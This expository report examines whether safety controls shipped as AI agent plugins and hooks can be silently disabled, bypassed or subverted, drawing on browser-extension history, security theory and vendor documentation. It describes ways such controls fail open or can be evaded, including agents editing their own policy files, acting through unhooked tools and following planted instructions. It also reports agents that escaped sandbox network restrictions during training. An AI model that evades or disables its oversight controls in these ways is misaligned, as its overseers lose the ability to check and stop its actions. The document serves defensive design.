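# Lessons from Browser Extension Security for Safety Controls Delivered as Agent Plugins

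## Extensions, plugins and hooks

A plugin is a package of code that adds functions to a larger program and usually comes from someone other than that program's maker. Web browsers and the programs that run websites have had plugins for well over a decade, and browser plugins are usually called extensions. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions on a computer such as running commands or editing files, now have them too. Some agent plugins are safety controls that block certain actions or hold them until a person approves. The long public record on browser extensions and website plugins is relevant to these controls because it shows how installed code can stop working or begin to harm the people who rely on it.

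### Browser extensions

*What is in the Chrome Web Store* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) describes browser extensions as third-party programs that users install to extend or customise a browser, such as to block advertisements or check grammar. An extension is a zipped bundle of the same kinds of files that make up a web page. Some of its code runs in the background, even when the user is idle. Other code, called content scripts, runs inside web pages and can read and change their contents. Even an honest extension often needs a lot of access. A grammar checker, for example, has to read what its user types.

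Every extension must include a manifest, a file that lists its structure and behaviour, according to Google's *Manifest file format*. The manifest also lists the websites the extension can access and the permissions it requests, which it needs in order to use most of the browser's special functions. Some permissions trigger a warning before installation, while the extension requests others during use. Google's *Declare permissions* explains that permissions help to limit the damage if malware compromises an extension. An extension that can access only a recipe site cannot read its user's bank statements, even if an attacker controls its code, but permissions limit the damage much less when an extension can access every website.

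Most people get extensions from a store. Google runs the Chrome Web Store for Chrome, the largest browser, and it held about 124,000 extensions in early 2023. Google reviews each submission before publication through a mix of manual and automated checks, and looks more closely at new developers, dangerous permission requests and large code changes. It also re-examines published extensions from time to time. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, if reviewers find malware, Chrome disables the extension on every device and tells the user why. If they find a lesser violation that still warrants removal, Google removes the extension from the store but leaves it on devices that already have it. Chrome disables those copies and notifies their users only if the developer leaves the problem unresolved for several weeks.

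Chrome updates extensions without the user's involvement. By default, it checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs them when the extension is idle, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. This delivers security fixes quickly, along with any other changes the author makes, so a user who installs an extension is trusting the author's future code as well as the current code. A company administrator can force an extension onto employees' browsers so that they cannot disable or remove it, and can hold it at a fixed version.

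### Website plugins

WordPress is a content-management system, a program that runs on a web server and lets people publish a site without writing its code. More than a third of the world's websites use it. The simplest WordPress plugin is one file of code with a header that gives the plugin's name. Plugins work through hooks, which are fixed points where WordPress calls any functions that plugins have attached. A plugin can use a hook to add a feature to the site or alter a page before it reaches the visitor, "without editing any core files", according to WordPress' *Plugin Basics*.

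That last property is the reason plugins exist. Every WordPress update overwrites the core files, so site owners who edit them lose their changes. The cardinal rule in WordPress' *Introduction to Plugin Development* is therefore to leave the core alone and put every change in a plugin. This arrangement matters for protective plugins because plugins share hooks, and one plugin can remove a function that another attached. WordPress tells developers to be careful when removing functions, because the effects on everything else that uses the hook are hard to see.

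WordPress has no counterpart to Chrome's permission system. *Mistrust Plugins You Must* (Sridhar, Fuller and colleagues, 2023) describes websites built almost entirely from un-vetted code with "limitless access to the webserver". *Introducing EmDash*, by Taylor and Kane of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says that nothing isolates a WordPress plugin, which has direct access to the site's database and files. Taylor and Kane had a strong reason to portray WordPress badly, since they were launching a rival whose main selling point is that it isolates plugins, but the academic paper agrees with them about access. "Un-vetted" is more debatable. *Introducing EmDash* reports that reviewers approve each plugin by hand before it enters the official WordPress directory, so the word better describes plugins from the many other places where site owners find them.

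### Agents, tool calls and hooks

An AI model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools. According to *Agent loop*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the model in each round either returns a final answer or requests one or more tool calls, whose results feed into the next round. A tool call is a single request to act, such as reading a file or running a command. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. From that one instruction, the model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant code, read it, edit it and run the tests again.

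The model acts on the computer only through an agent framework, the program around it that receives each tool call and carries it out or refuses it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls this layer an "agentic harness". Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other command-line work, is a widely documented example. It can run any command that its user could run, and how often it stops to ask depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, the framework asks the user before it edits files or runs commands. In auto mode, the default for ordinary interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky, without asking anyone. A company that wants a person to decide on certain kinds of action therefore can't rely on the default mode.

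Claude Code's hooks work on the same principle as WordPress's. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* defines them as user-specified commands that the framework runs at particular points, such as before each tool call. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it or have the framework ask the user to approve it. One of Anthropic's examples uses one hook to log every command and another to stop a destructive deletion. A hook runs every time, whereas a model may not follow an instruction to be careful. This advantage depends on the framework continuing to call the hook and act on its answer, and vendors' documentation describes several conditions on that.

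Anthropic's *Plugins reference* defines an agent plugin as a self-contained directory of components, including hooks, connections to outside tools, and skills, which are sets of instructions (sometimes with scripts) that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People find and install these plugins much as they do browser extensions, from a catalogue and in some cases with automatic updates. But hooks run outside any sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, so a plugin's access is closer to that of a WordPress plugin. Agents also add a difficulty that browsers mostly lack, because an agent can run commands on its user's computer, which a web page normally cannot do. A safety control may therefore run in the same user account as the agent it is meant to control.

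### Why people deliver safety controls as plugins

The main reason is convenience. When Anthropic introduced plugins in October 2025, it stressed that they install with a single command and that anyone can build one or host a marketplace, a catalogue from which other people install them. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* gives the example of an engineering leader who wants specific hooks to run for a whole team's code reviews or tests. A security team that wants a check on dangerous actions has much the same need. With a plugin, it can write the check once and share it, without waiting for the framework's maker to build the feature or maintaining a modified copy of the framework, where the next update would undo the changes.

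The same announcement describes plugins as designed to be switched on and off, and encourages users to disable the ones they don't currently need. This suits a plugin that formats code but is a problem for a safety control, because the person who finds the control annoying may also be able to turn it off. Managed settings, which an administrator sets for everyone in an organisation, partly address this. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, users can turn off a plugin they installed themselves, but they cannot use the plugin panel to disable or uninstall one that their organisation installed through managed settings. Chrome's forced installation serves the same purpose. Whether a company leaves installation to users or enforces it centrally makes a large difference to how a safety control can fail.

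### One control on 1,000 machines

Suppose a company's employees use an agent on 1,000 machines, and the company requires the agent to ask a person before it deletes files. To enforce this, the security team installs a plugin on every machine. The plugin has one hook, which the framework calls before each tool call. If the call would delete files, the hook returns "ask", and the framework shows a prompt and holds the deletion until the employee at that machine approves or refuses it. The hook does not intervene in other calls.

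If the agent deletes a folder on one of these machines and nobody saw a prompt, there are three possible explanations.

The control was *disabled* if the hook did not run. The employee may have switched the plugin off because its prompts slowed the work down, or the installation may never have finished on a new laptop. The control also counts as disabled if the hook crashes before returning a result and the framework lets the deletion go ahead, which engineers call failing open. A framework that fails closed stops the action when it gets no valid result.

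The control was *bypassed* if the hook was running properly but the deletion did not pass through it. A hook receives only the kinds of tool call its author registered it for, and an agent can often do the same task in more than one way. Anthropic warns in its guide that a hook registered for the file-editing tools does not detect changes an agent makes to files by running commands.

The control was *subverted* if the deletion passed through the hook but the hook did the wrong thing. Someone who had bought the plugin or taken over its author's account could release a version that never flags a deletion. A faulty update that misclassifies deletions as harmless would have the same result without an attacker. A subverted hook might also keep prompting correctly about deletions while copying the company's files elsewhere, so its prompts would not be evidence that the plugin was sound.

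These failures are worth distinguishing because they leave different traces and put different numbers of machines at risk. If the security team keeps a list of the machines running the hook, a machine with a disabled control will be missing from the list, but one with a bypassed or subverted control will still be on it. If a subverted plugin writes its own log, the log may also be false. An employee who switches off the plugin exposes one machine, while a bad automatic update can reach all 1,000 before anyone has looked at it.

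Any of these failures is *silent* if nobody responsible for the control is told. In the example, the security team is responsible because it chose the control and answers for it. If an employee turns the plugin off and the team doesn't know, the failure is silent. If the framework would not start without the plugin, or alerted the team, the company would have an inconvenience instead of a hidden gap. Silent failures are easy to miss with this sort of control because a prompt appears only when the agent tries to delete something, so a week without prompts looks the same on a protected machine as on an unprotected one.

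This happens in browsers in a mild form. If the new version of an extension requires a newer Chrome than a user has, that user will, in Google's words, "silently stop receiving updates". The old version stays installed, and the user gets no notice that it is out of date.

### The question and the evidence

The question is whether a safety control delivered as an agent plugin can be silently disabled, bypassed or subverted, and what would make that less likely. Agent plugins are new, and much of the evidence comes from browsers and websites, so it applies only to the extent that the mechanisms are similar.

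- Security theory can show what a control needs if the people or programs it restrains are able to reach it, though not whether any product meets the need.
- Vendors' documentation can show how a framework's maker intends hooks, plugins and updates to behave, including what should happen when a hook fails.
- User studies can show whether people understand the permissions they grant and notice when those permissions change.
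- Measurements of whole stores can show how common stale, vulnerable and malicious plugins are, within the limits of what the researchers were able to detect.
- Case reports can show in detail how a trusted plugin turned malicious or a protective one stopped protecting, but a handful of cases gives no rate.
- Evaluations of remedies can show whether measures such as store review or narrower permissions reduced the harm where somebody tried them.

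## What security theory requires of a control that others can switch off

In the 1970s, computer security researchers worked out what a control needs if the people or programs it restrains may try to bypass it. They were thinking of shared military computers, but a safety plugin faces a similar problem because it must restrain other programs on the same machine. By their standards, an optional hook is useful for catching mistakes but weak against anyone who wants to remove it.

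### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, identified the main obstacle as the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach data he isn't cleared to see. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the first program's user may do.

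Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that others can alter. The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own programs. And it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. Operating systems at the time had 100,000 instructions or more, much of it code with unrestricted access to memory, and Anderson saw no practical way to check that much code. If one small part made all the security decisions, flaws elsewhere would matter less.

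Anderson also assessed large software packages, similar to safety plugins, that some Air Force organisations had written to sit between application programs and the operating system. He judged that these gave some security as long as no programmer was hostile, but "little protection against a hostile programmer".

### Defaults and privileges

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which are directly relevant to hooks.

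*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. It extends Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor by explicitly covering start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier permission, which may have changed since.

*Fail-safe defaults* means refusing an action unless there is a reason to permit it. The main argument for this is that people are more likely to notice the resulting mistakes. If a company lists the actions its agents may take and forgets one, an agent fails to do something legitimate and an employee complains. If the company instead lists the forbidden actions and forgets one, the agent can take that action, possibly without anyone noticing.

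*Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the access that the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one is not necessarily insecure but deserves a careful look. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) reports that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". That is unfortunate because hooks depend heavily on complete mediation.

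### How an optional hook measures up

Take the deletion hook from the example of 1,000 machines, and suppose that employees install the plugin themselves and can remove it.

The plugin is not tamper-proof. The employee can turn it off, its author can change it through an update, and any program running under the employee's account may be able to alter the files that hold it and its settings.

It is harder to say whether the framework always calls the hook. Even if it does so before every tool call, a tool call doesn't always reveal its effects. *Tether* (2026) points out that existing monitors for agents assume structured requests with known meanings, an assumption that terminal commands don't meet. *Kairos* (2026) similarly notes that a monitor at the tool-call level observes only the actions an agent declares. If an agent asks to run a set of tests and one of them deletes a folder, the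 hook receives only the request to run the tests.

A framework may also stop calling a hook that is still switched on. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this in one of the five frameworks they studied in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*. After ordinary changes to plugin settings, the framework no longer consulted a policy plugin about file edits. An edit that the policy prohibited went ahead once the operator approved it in a separate prompt. The plugin manager gave no warning, and the policy plugin still blocked a forbidden read, so a quick test might have missed the failure. When five AI models chose their own actions, the plugin checked all 28 of their file reads and none of their 28 edits. On one coding task, the existing tests did not reveal the failure either, since the agent's code passed all 390 whether or not the policy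 had checked its edits.

In a second framework, a saved approval had a similar effect, which is the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembered permissions. Hookify, a plugin from the makers of Claude Code, kept working in the one such case that Xia and colleagues tried. They chose their cases to cover different designs, so the results don't give a failure rate. The failures happened during routine use, with nobody attacking the control.

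A hook does better on size, because code that recognises common deletion commands can be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core functions also have machine-checked proofs. Those proofs still depend on somebody protecting the monitor, and the path by which calls reach it, from modification, and the monitor can enforce only rules that somebody has written. An ordinary hook also relies on the framework around it, which is far larger and changes often. If the hook relies on another AI model to judge each action, its small size is misleading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that such a judge has no precise specification to check it against, and that an attacker can craft inputs to exploit gaps in its reasoning.

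The deletion hook's default is permissive in two ways. It allows any action it doesn't recognise as a deletion, and if the plugin is missing, the framework carries on without it. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) instead recommends denying by default and escalating unknown actions. But a general-purpose agent runs new and unusual commands as a normal part of its work, and each one would interrupt somebody.

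Least privilege applies to both the agent and the plugin. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) advises developers to remove an unsafe tool from the agent's list instead of blocking its use, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. That restriction holds even if no hook runs. The plugin also has more access than it needs, because a deletion hook only has to read a proposed action and return an answer.

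Saltzer and Schroeder thought a mechanism that people can deliberately bypass has little value as protection, though it may do a lot to prevent accidents. An optional hook is mostly a way to prevent accidents. It can be well worth having if the usual problem is an agent that misunderstands a request and tries to delete the wrong folder by ordinary means.

### The 2010 design for Chrome extensions

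Browser makers faced the same questions about extensions. In the old Firefox system, an extension ran with its user's full privileges, so it could read or write any file and start other programs. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. They worried that well-intentioned developers would write buggy code, which a malicious website could exploit to gain the extension's privileges. They proposed a system that combined least privilege, privilege separation and strong isolation, and Chrome adopted it.

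*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) describes a design that splits each extension into two parts. Content scripts interact with web pages, where attacks are most likely, and have almost no privileges. The core holds the privileges and has no direct contact with pages. The two parts run in separate processes and communicate by messages, so an attacker who takes over a content script gains control of the page it is on and can send messages to the core. Isolation keeps a page's own code from accessing a content script's functions and variables, even though both work on the same page. If an attacker compromises the core anyway, the permissions that the extension declared limit what the attacker can do there.

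The design worked fairly well against the attacks it was built for. Carlini and colleagues reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Only three extensions had vulnerable content scripts, and the researchers credited isolation for the low number. Vulnerabilities in the core were more common, affecting 27 extensions, and permissions significantly reduced the severity of half of these. In 31 extensions, there was a vulnerability because the developer had skipped one of two simple, optional precautions. The researchers concluded that browsers should make such precautions mandatory. *Extending a Hand to Attackers*, a later study of the extension architecture, found 59 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions and attributed them to security requirements that developers struggle to meet.

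These defenses were not meant to stop a hostile author. Carlini and colleagues left malicious extensions out of their study, saying that these need "completely different tactics", such as security scans of the store and user ratings. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012) demonstrated attacks by malicious extensions that Chrome's model did not prevent. The attacks were possible because Chrome protected extensions from web pages but did not protect the data in those pages from extensions, as Heule, Rifkin and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser*. Separating the two halves of an extension achieves little if the same hostile person writes both, though narrow permissions would still limit the harm.

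Least privilege limits the damage a subverted control can do elsewhere, but it doesn't make the control's answers more trustworthy. This gap matters more for a safety control than for most extensions. Suppose a framework ran the deletion hook in a sandbox with no access to files or the network. An attacker who took over the plugin could no longer use it to steal anything, but could still make it approve every deletion.

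### Where the comparison with browsers breaks

A web page normally can't change the browser's extension settings, so even a site that loses money to an ad blocker can't switch it off. Browser makers deliberately limit what pages can do. Heule and colleagues describe how they added features to the web without unsafely exposing the underlying operating system, and how a page from one site generally can't read or write another site's content.

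An agent that runs commands may have no such barrier. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), production agent systems most often use configuration files to define which tools, files and networks an agent can access. If the agent runs under its user's account and the user can edit those files, the agent may be able to edit them too. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) concludes that an agent able to rewrite its own policy files or unload its guards "has already escaped mediation". Such an agent is more like a program already running on the user's computer, which the browser's rules for web pages do not confine.

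This matters even if the agent isn't malicious. It might change a setting while trying to fix an error, or follow instructions that an attacker planted in a document. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* compares the second case to the "confused deputy", a problem the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that acts for two parties and can't keep their authority separate. Here the parties are the user and whoever wrote the text the agent has just read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends treating the model as a possible attacker of its own controls, whatever its intentions, much as an operating system must handle any request from a hostile program.

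The barrier is missing because of how the control was installed, and a company can put it back. It can run the agent under a separate account that has no right to change the control's files, confine the agent to a sandbox, or put the control in managed settings. *Kairos*, for example, describes a monitor that sits outside the agent's isolated environment and sees everything that enters or leaves, so its coverage does not depend on which tool the agent uses.

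This reply is largely right, and it rules out any general claim that a plugin can't be a serious control. But it has limits, because a monitor at the outer boundary receives low-level events and may not have enough information to determine their purpose. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues for a monitor that the agent can't bypass, but says the monitor must account for the agent's intent as well as the operation it requests. A hook is often better placed to do that because it receives the agent's request in a more readable form, which is a reason to use both a hook and an outer monitor.

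The barrier may also have holes. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation got around their network restrictions through a service shared by separate runs, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' own safeguards for this work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to incomplete mediation and excessive access, and says it doesn't prove that containment is impossible. That seems fair, but it also means that a company can't assume a system meets the requirement because it is described as "sandboxed".

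A barrier between the agent and the plugin also does not restrain the plugin's author. If the author turns hostile and the company forces the latest version onto every machine, central management will spread the bad version more thoroughly than employees would have on their own.

### Six conditions on 1,000 machines

Even without an attacker, the hook in the example protects a machine at a given moment only if the plugin is installed, enabled and loaded, the framework calls the hook for the deletion, the hook answers in time, and its code is authentic, meaning that it is the code the security team chose. If the framework doesn't call the hook for that deletion, the control is bypassed. If the code isn't authentic, the control may be subverted. If any other condition fails, the control is disabled, assuming that the framework fails open.

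Suppose each condition holds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.99 multiplied by itself six times:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.941

So the control works 94.1% of the time, leaving about 59 of the 1,000 machines uncovered on average. For the control to work 99% of the time, each condition would have to hold about 99.83% of the time.

Treating the failures as independent is a simplification, since a plugin that isn't installed can't be loaded either. The average number of uncovered laptops must be between 10, if the same ten neglected laptops fail every condition, and 60, if no laptop fails more than one.

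A shared cause changes how the failures are spread over time. Suppose the plugin fails to load only when its author ships a broken update, which happens in one week out of 100 and affects every machine. Loading still succeeds 99% of the time. In the other 99 weeks, the remaining five conditions leave about 49 machines uncovered, slightly fewer than before. In the bad week, all 1,000 are uncovered. The average over the 100 weeks is still 59, but a security team that prepares for a few dozen scattered gaps won't be ready for the week when no machine has a working control.

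A second control helps only if it can fail independently of the first. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* recommends several independently designed layers, so that no single bypass is enough. Two independent controls that each work 94.1% of the time would leave three or four machines in 1,000 with neither working. Two hooks in the same plugin might leave nearly 59, because whatever stops one from loading will usually stop the other.

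Fail-safe defaults reduce the number of uncovered machines more directly. If the framework refuses to run without the plugin, and stops any deletion for which it gets no answer in time, only two conditions can still fail silently: that the framework calls the hook, and that the code is authentic. If each holds on 99% of machines, about 20 of the 1,000 are left uncovered. A serious drawback is that a broken update would stop the agent on all 1,000 machines, though the company would know about it within minutes.

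The 99% figures are invented, and theory can't supply real ones. It can identify the conditions that have to hold, but not how often employees switch plugins off, updates break them or agents change their own settings. Collections of incidents don't provide these rates either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of the agent framework contributed to misuse in 218 of 290 reports, with guardrail failures in 147. Those numbers suggest that such failures often contribute when something goes wrong. They are not failure rates, because nobody counted the times when the guardrails worked, and a machine that lost its hook without a bad deletion would probably never appear in a report.

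## What agent frameworks document about their hooks

How many of the 1,000 machines lose their deletion check depends largely on what the framework does when a hook returns no result, and on who can turn the hook off. Vendors document both. In all the frameworks below, a hook can block an action, but if the hook itself fails, most frameworks allow the action by default. Several let an administrator install hooks that ordinary users can't turn off, but that protection doesn't always cover agents running in the cloud.

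Documentation is good evidence of how a vendor intends its product to behave, especially where the vendor admits a weakness. It can't prove that the software behaves that way or show how people have configured it. It also goes out of date quickly, so each description below is dated.

### One deletion in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, as of 22 November 2026, follows a single tool call through a hook that blocks destructive commands. In the example, the agent decides to delete a temporary folder and its contents.

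1. Before running the command, Claude Code fires an event, a signal that the agent has reached a point where hooks can run. The event carries the name of the tool and the exact command.
2. A filter compares the tool's name with the one the hook's author registered. An optional second filter looks at the command, so that the hook starts only for deletions. If either filter finds no match, the hook never starts.
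3. The hook, a short script, reads the command, recognises the deletion of a whole folder and returns "deny" with a reason.
4. Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

If the agent deletes a single file instead, both filters still match, but the script finds nothing to block and exits without output. Claude Code then puts the call through its normal permission flow rather than treating the lack of output as approval.

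In auto mode, that means the classifier normally decides, so a company that wants a person to approve every deletion needs a hook that returns "ask" each time, like the one in the 1,000-machine example. "Ask" normally sends the call to a person, whatever the classifier would have decided. If the agent is running unattended and nobody can answer, Claude Code denies the call.

When several hooks respond to the same event, Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the strictest result, so a refusal overrides a request for approval, which overrides an approval. A hook's approval also can't override a rule in the permission system that denies the action or requires a prompt. A second plugin therefore can't cancel the deletion hook's prompt just by approving the call. This is safer than the WordPress design, where one plugin can remove a function that another has attached.

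A hook can approve or refuse a tool call, or rewrite it before it runs, for example to add a safer option to a command. That is a lot of power to give a plugin whose author might later turn hostile. Claude Code limits the risk somewhat by checking the rewritten call against its permission rules.

### When the hook breaks

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, which by convention is 0 for success and 1 for failure. A Claude Code hook can refuse an action either by returning a written decision or by finishing with code 2. If it finishes with code 1 and no valid decision, Claude Code treats this as a malfunction and proceeds with the action. Anthropic warns about this because a developer who follows the usual convention could easily write a hook that is meant to refuse actions but never does.

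The same thing happens by default if the script is missing, crashes or returns malformed output, or if the hook can't reach a web service it relies on. If such a hook hangs, Claude Code normally waits up to ten minutes, then cancels it and lets the call continue through the normal permission flow. Anthropic advises, "don't count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

Claude Code's hooks therefore fail open by default. The normal checks still apply, but in auto mode the company in the example would lose the human decision it installed the hook to get.

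Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has let a hook's author make the hook fail closed. Claude Code then blocks the action if the hook can't start, crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. The option covers hooks that run a command or call a web service. It has no effect on background hooks, which can't block an action because the agent doesn't wait for them.

This option greatly reduces the number of ways the control can fail silently, but it has two limits. First, it is set in each hook's definition, so a company that installs someone else's safety plugin gets the plugin author's choice. Second, it works only if Claude Code has registered the hook, so it doesn't help if the plugin never finished installing.

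A hook defined directly in managed settings does better in the second case because its definition and script can be stored in different places. If the script goes missing, the definition may survive, and Claude Code would then try to run the script, fail to find it and block the action. With a plugin, the definition and script are usually installed together, so they disappear together too.

The default response to a failed hook also varies by machine and application. On Windows computers without Git Bash, a program many developers use to run commands, some failing hooks block the action instead of letting it through. Installing Git Bash can reverse this. In applications built with Anthropic's development kit, a hook written as part of the application blocks the tool call if it times out. When the same safety script fails on two machines, one may therefore block the action while the other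 allows it, which is a good reason to set the behaviour explicitly.

### Actions that never reach the hook

Even a hook that fails closed can't stop an action it never receives. Claude Code's filters work only if the hook's author knows the names of the tools the agent will use. A hook registered for one command shell won't run on Windows machines where the agent uses another. If the author gets the name of a plugin's tool slightly wrong, the filter matches nothing. In both cases the hook never starts, so it produces no error.

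The filter that checks the contents of commands is more conservative, because Claude Code starts the hook anyway if it can't work out what a command will run. This is a sensible use of fail-safe defaults, but Anthropic describes the filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm rules about what an agent may do.

Some information reaches the model without any tool call. If a user mentions a file in a prompt, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents directly, so a hook that guards file reading doesn't run. Permission rules can cover this case, but they only partly cover changes an agent makes to files by running commands, so Anthropic also refers readers to a sandbox.

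OpenAI's *Hooks*, dated 26 May 2026, covers the hooks in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI calls the hook that runs before a tool call "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. At that date, the hook also missed some commands that Codex ran through a newer mechanism.

According to these vendors, hooks don't provide the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder asked for. A company that uses a hook as its only control would rely on it more than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

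### Who can turn a hook off

Claude Code accepts hooks from a user's personal settings, a project's settings, managed settings, plugins and skills. It also accepts them from the definitions of subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. The source affects how long a hook stays active. A plugin's hooks run only while the plugin is enabled. A skill's hooks start when someone or the agent invokes the skill and last for the rest of the session. A subagent's hooks stop when it finishes.

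Claude Code merges these entries, so a project that defines its own hooks doesn't replace the organisation's. Hooks from settings and plugins also run inside subagents, so if the main agent hands a cleanup job to a subagent, the deletion hook still receives the subagent's tool calls.

Users can switch off their own hooks, and a project's settings can also affect whether hooks run. Neither can disable hooks an administrator defined in managed settings.

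An administrator can also allow only managed hooks to run. Anthropic says that this blocks hooks from users, projects and ordinary plugins, but not from plugins that the administrator has force-enabled through managed settings. The company in the example could keep its deletion plugin while blocking hooks from other people's plugins. That would also reduce the risk from a hostile plugin, since hooks run with the user's full access to files.

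When an administrator restricts hooks in this way, Claude Code also disables plugins whose source is a command, even force-enabled ones, unless the administrator makes an exception. Restricting hooks could therefore disable a safety plugin that the same administrator had required. Anthropic documents this behaviour, but someone who reads only about the exemption for force-enabled plugins could miss it.

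Anthropic states that users can't disable hooks defined in managed settings. This doesn't establish whether hooks inside a force-enabled plugin have the same protection from every setting, so the administrator should also test them before the company relies on that protection.

Hooks can also help guard the configuration. Claude Code triggers an event when a settings file changes during a session, and a hook can log the change or stop it from taking effect. This would help if an agent or another program tried to alter the settings partway through a task. The event doesn't let a hook block changes to managed policy, so a project can't use it to resist the administrator. But the hook that watches the settings also needs protection, because whoever removes the deletion hook may remove that one too.

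### Agents that run in the cloud

Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read an employee's personal settings. If the employee runs a task on a laptop and later gives a similar one to an agent in a cloud session, the hooks in those settings won't run for the second task.

When an organisation hosts these remote sessions on its own machines, Anthropic says that Claude Code will run hooks the operator has placed there. It will also run hooks from a managed settings file on the machine, but by default only if the organisation isn't already supplying managed settings from a server or through device-management software. An administrator who uses two of these channels may therefore find that hooks from only one of them run.

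Cursor's *Hooks*, dated 4 September 2026, describes a similar gap in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's cloud agents run hooks stored with the project and, on the Enterprise plan, hooks that the organisation manages, but they don't run personal hooks. Cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, where no hooks run. This shouldn't matter much for a deletion hook, but it would for a hook that keeps the agent from reading confidential files.

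The gap is wider in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. As of 26 August 2026, administrators could install policy hooks that users could not disable in Copilot CLI, which runs on a developer's computer. Copilot's cloud agent did not support policy hooks and by default loaded hooks only from the repository it was working on, so the strength of a control there depended on who could change the repository.

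The cloud agent also had advance permission to use all its tools, and no user was present to answer a prompt. If a hook times out on a laptop, the developer may still get an ordinary permission prompt, but in the cloud agent nothing in the permission flow would stop the call.

For the company with 1,000 machines, a complete list of protected laptops would not reveal this problem. Every laptop could be running the hook correctly while an employee's cloud agent, which doesn't run the hook, deletes files.

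### How the frameworks compare

Google documents hooks for its command-line agent in *Gemini CLI hooks* (14 August 2026) and *Hooks reference* (26 August). OpenClaw, another agent framework, lets plugins use hooks to block a call or require approval, as described in its *Tool call policy hooks* (9 September). The ability to block is therefore common. The frameworks in the table differ much more in what they do when a hook breaks.

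| Framework, source and date | Can a hook block a tool call? | What happens if the hook fails? | Who can turn it off? | Who is told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, 22 Nov 2026) | Yes | Fails open by default, with some exceptions; the author can choose to fail closed | Users, except for managed hooks | The user, through a notice in the session |
| Codex (OpenAI, 26 May 2026) | Yes, for some tools | Fails open on unsupported answers; crashes and timeouts not stated | Users, except for managed hooks if the administrator also locks the hook feature on | Codex reports the error; recipient not stated |
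| Copilot CLI (GitHub, 26 Aug 2026) | Yes | Fails closed on crashes and error codes; fails open on timeouts, unreadable output and failed web requests | Users, except for policy hooks | Warning on a timeout; other failures not fully stated |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub, 26 Aug 2026) | Yes | Same as Copilot CLI | People who can change the repository's hook files | No notifications to a user |
| Cursor (Cursor, 4 Sep 2026) | Yes | Fails open by default; the author can choose to fail closed | Whether users can disable an organisation's hooks not stated | Errors appear in a hooks panel and log |
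| Gemini CLI (Google, 14 Aug 2026; Google, 26 Aug 2026) | Yes | Fails open on most error codes and unreadable output; timeouts not stated | Users; protection for an organisation's hooks not stated | The user, through a warning after most error codes |

"Not stated" means that the hook documentation named in that row does not cover the point. The Codex row is the oldest and probably the least reliable guide to current behaviour. OpenAI listed background hooks as unsupported in May, but by 25 August *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) had described them.

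Copilot CLI is the strictest of these frameworks about crashes. If a command hook crashes or returns an error code before a tool call, Copilot denies the call, even if the hook had already printed an approval. But a timeout always fails open, including for policy hooks. GitHub's reason is that "a slow or unreachable hook must not silently block tool calls or work".

This concern is reasonable, because if every agent waits on one slow server, a minor fault can stop a whole company's work, and the developers may not know why. But GitHub's choice also means that a slow server can disable a safety control. Suppose the deletion hook consults a central policy server, and a slowdown there makes the hook exceed Copilot's default limit of 30 seconds. All 1,000 machines could lose the check at once, as they would after a broken plugin update. Claude Code and Cursor also fail open by default, but they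 let the hook's author choose to fail closed on a timeout.

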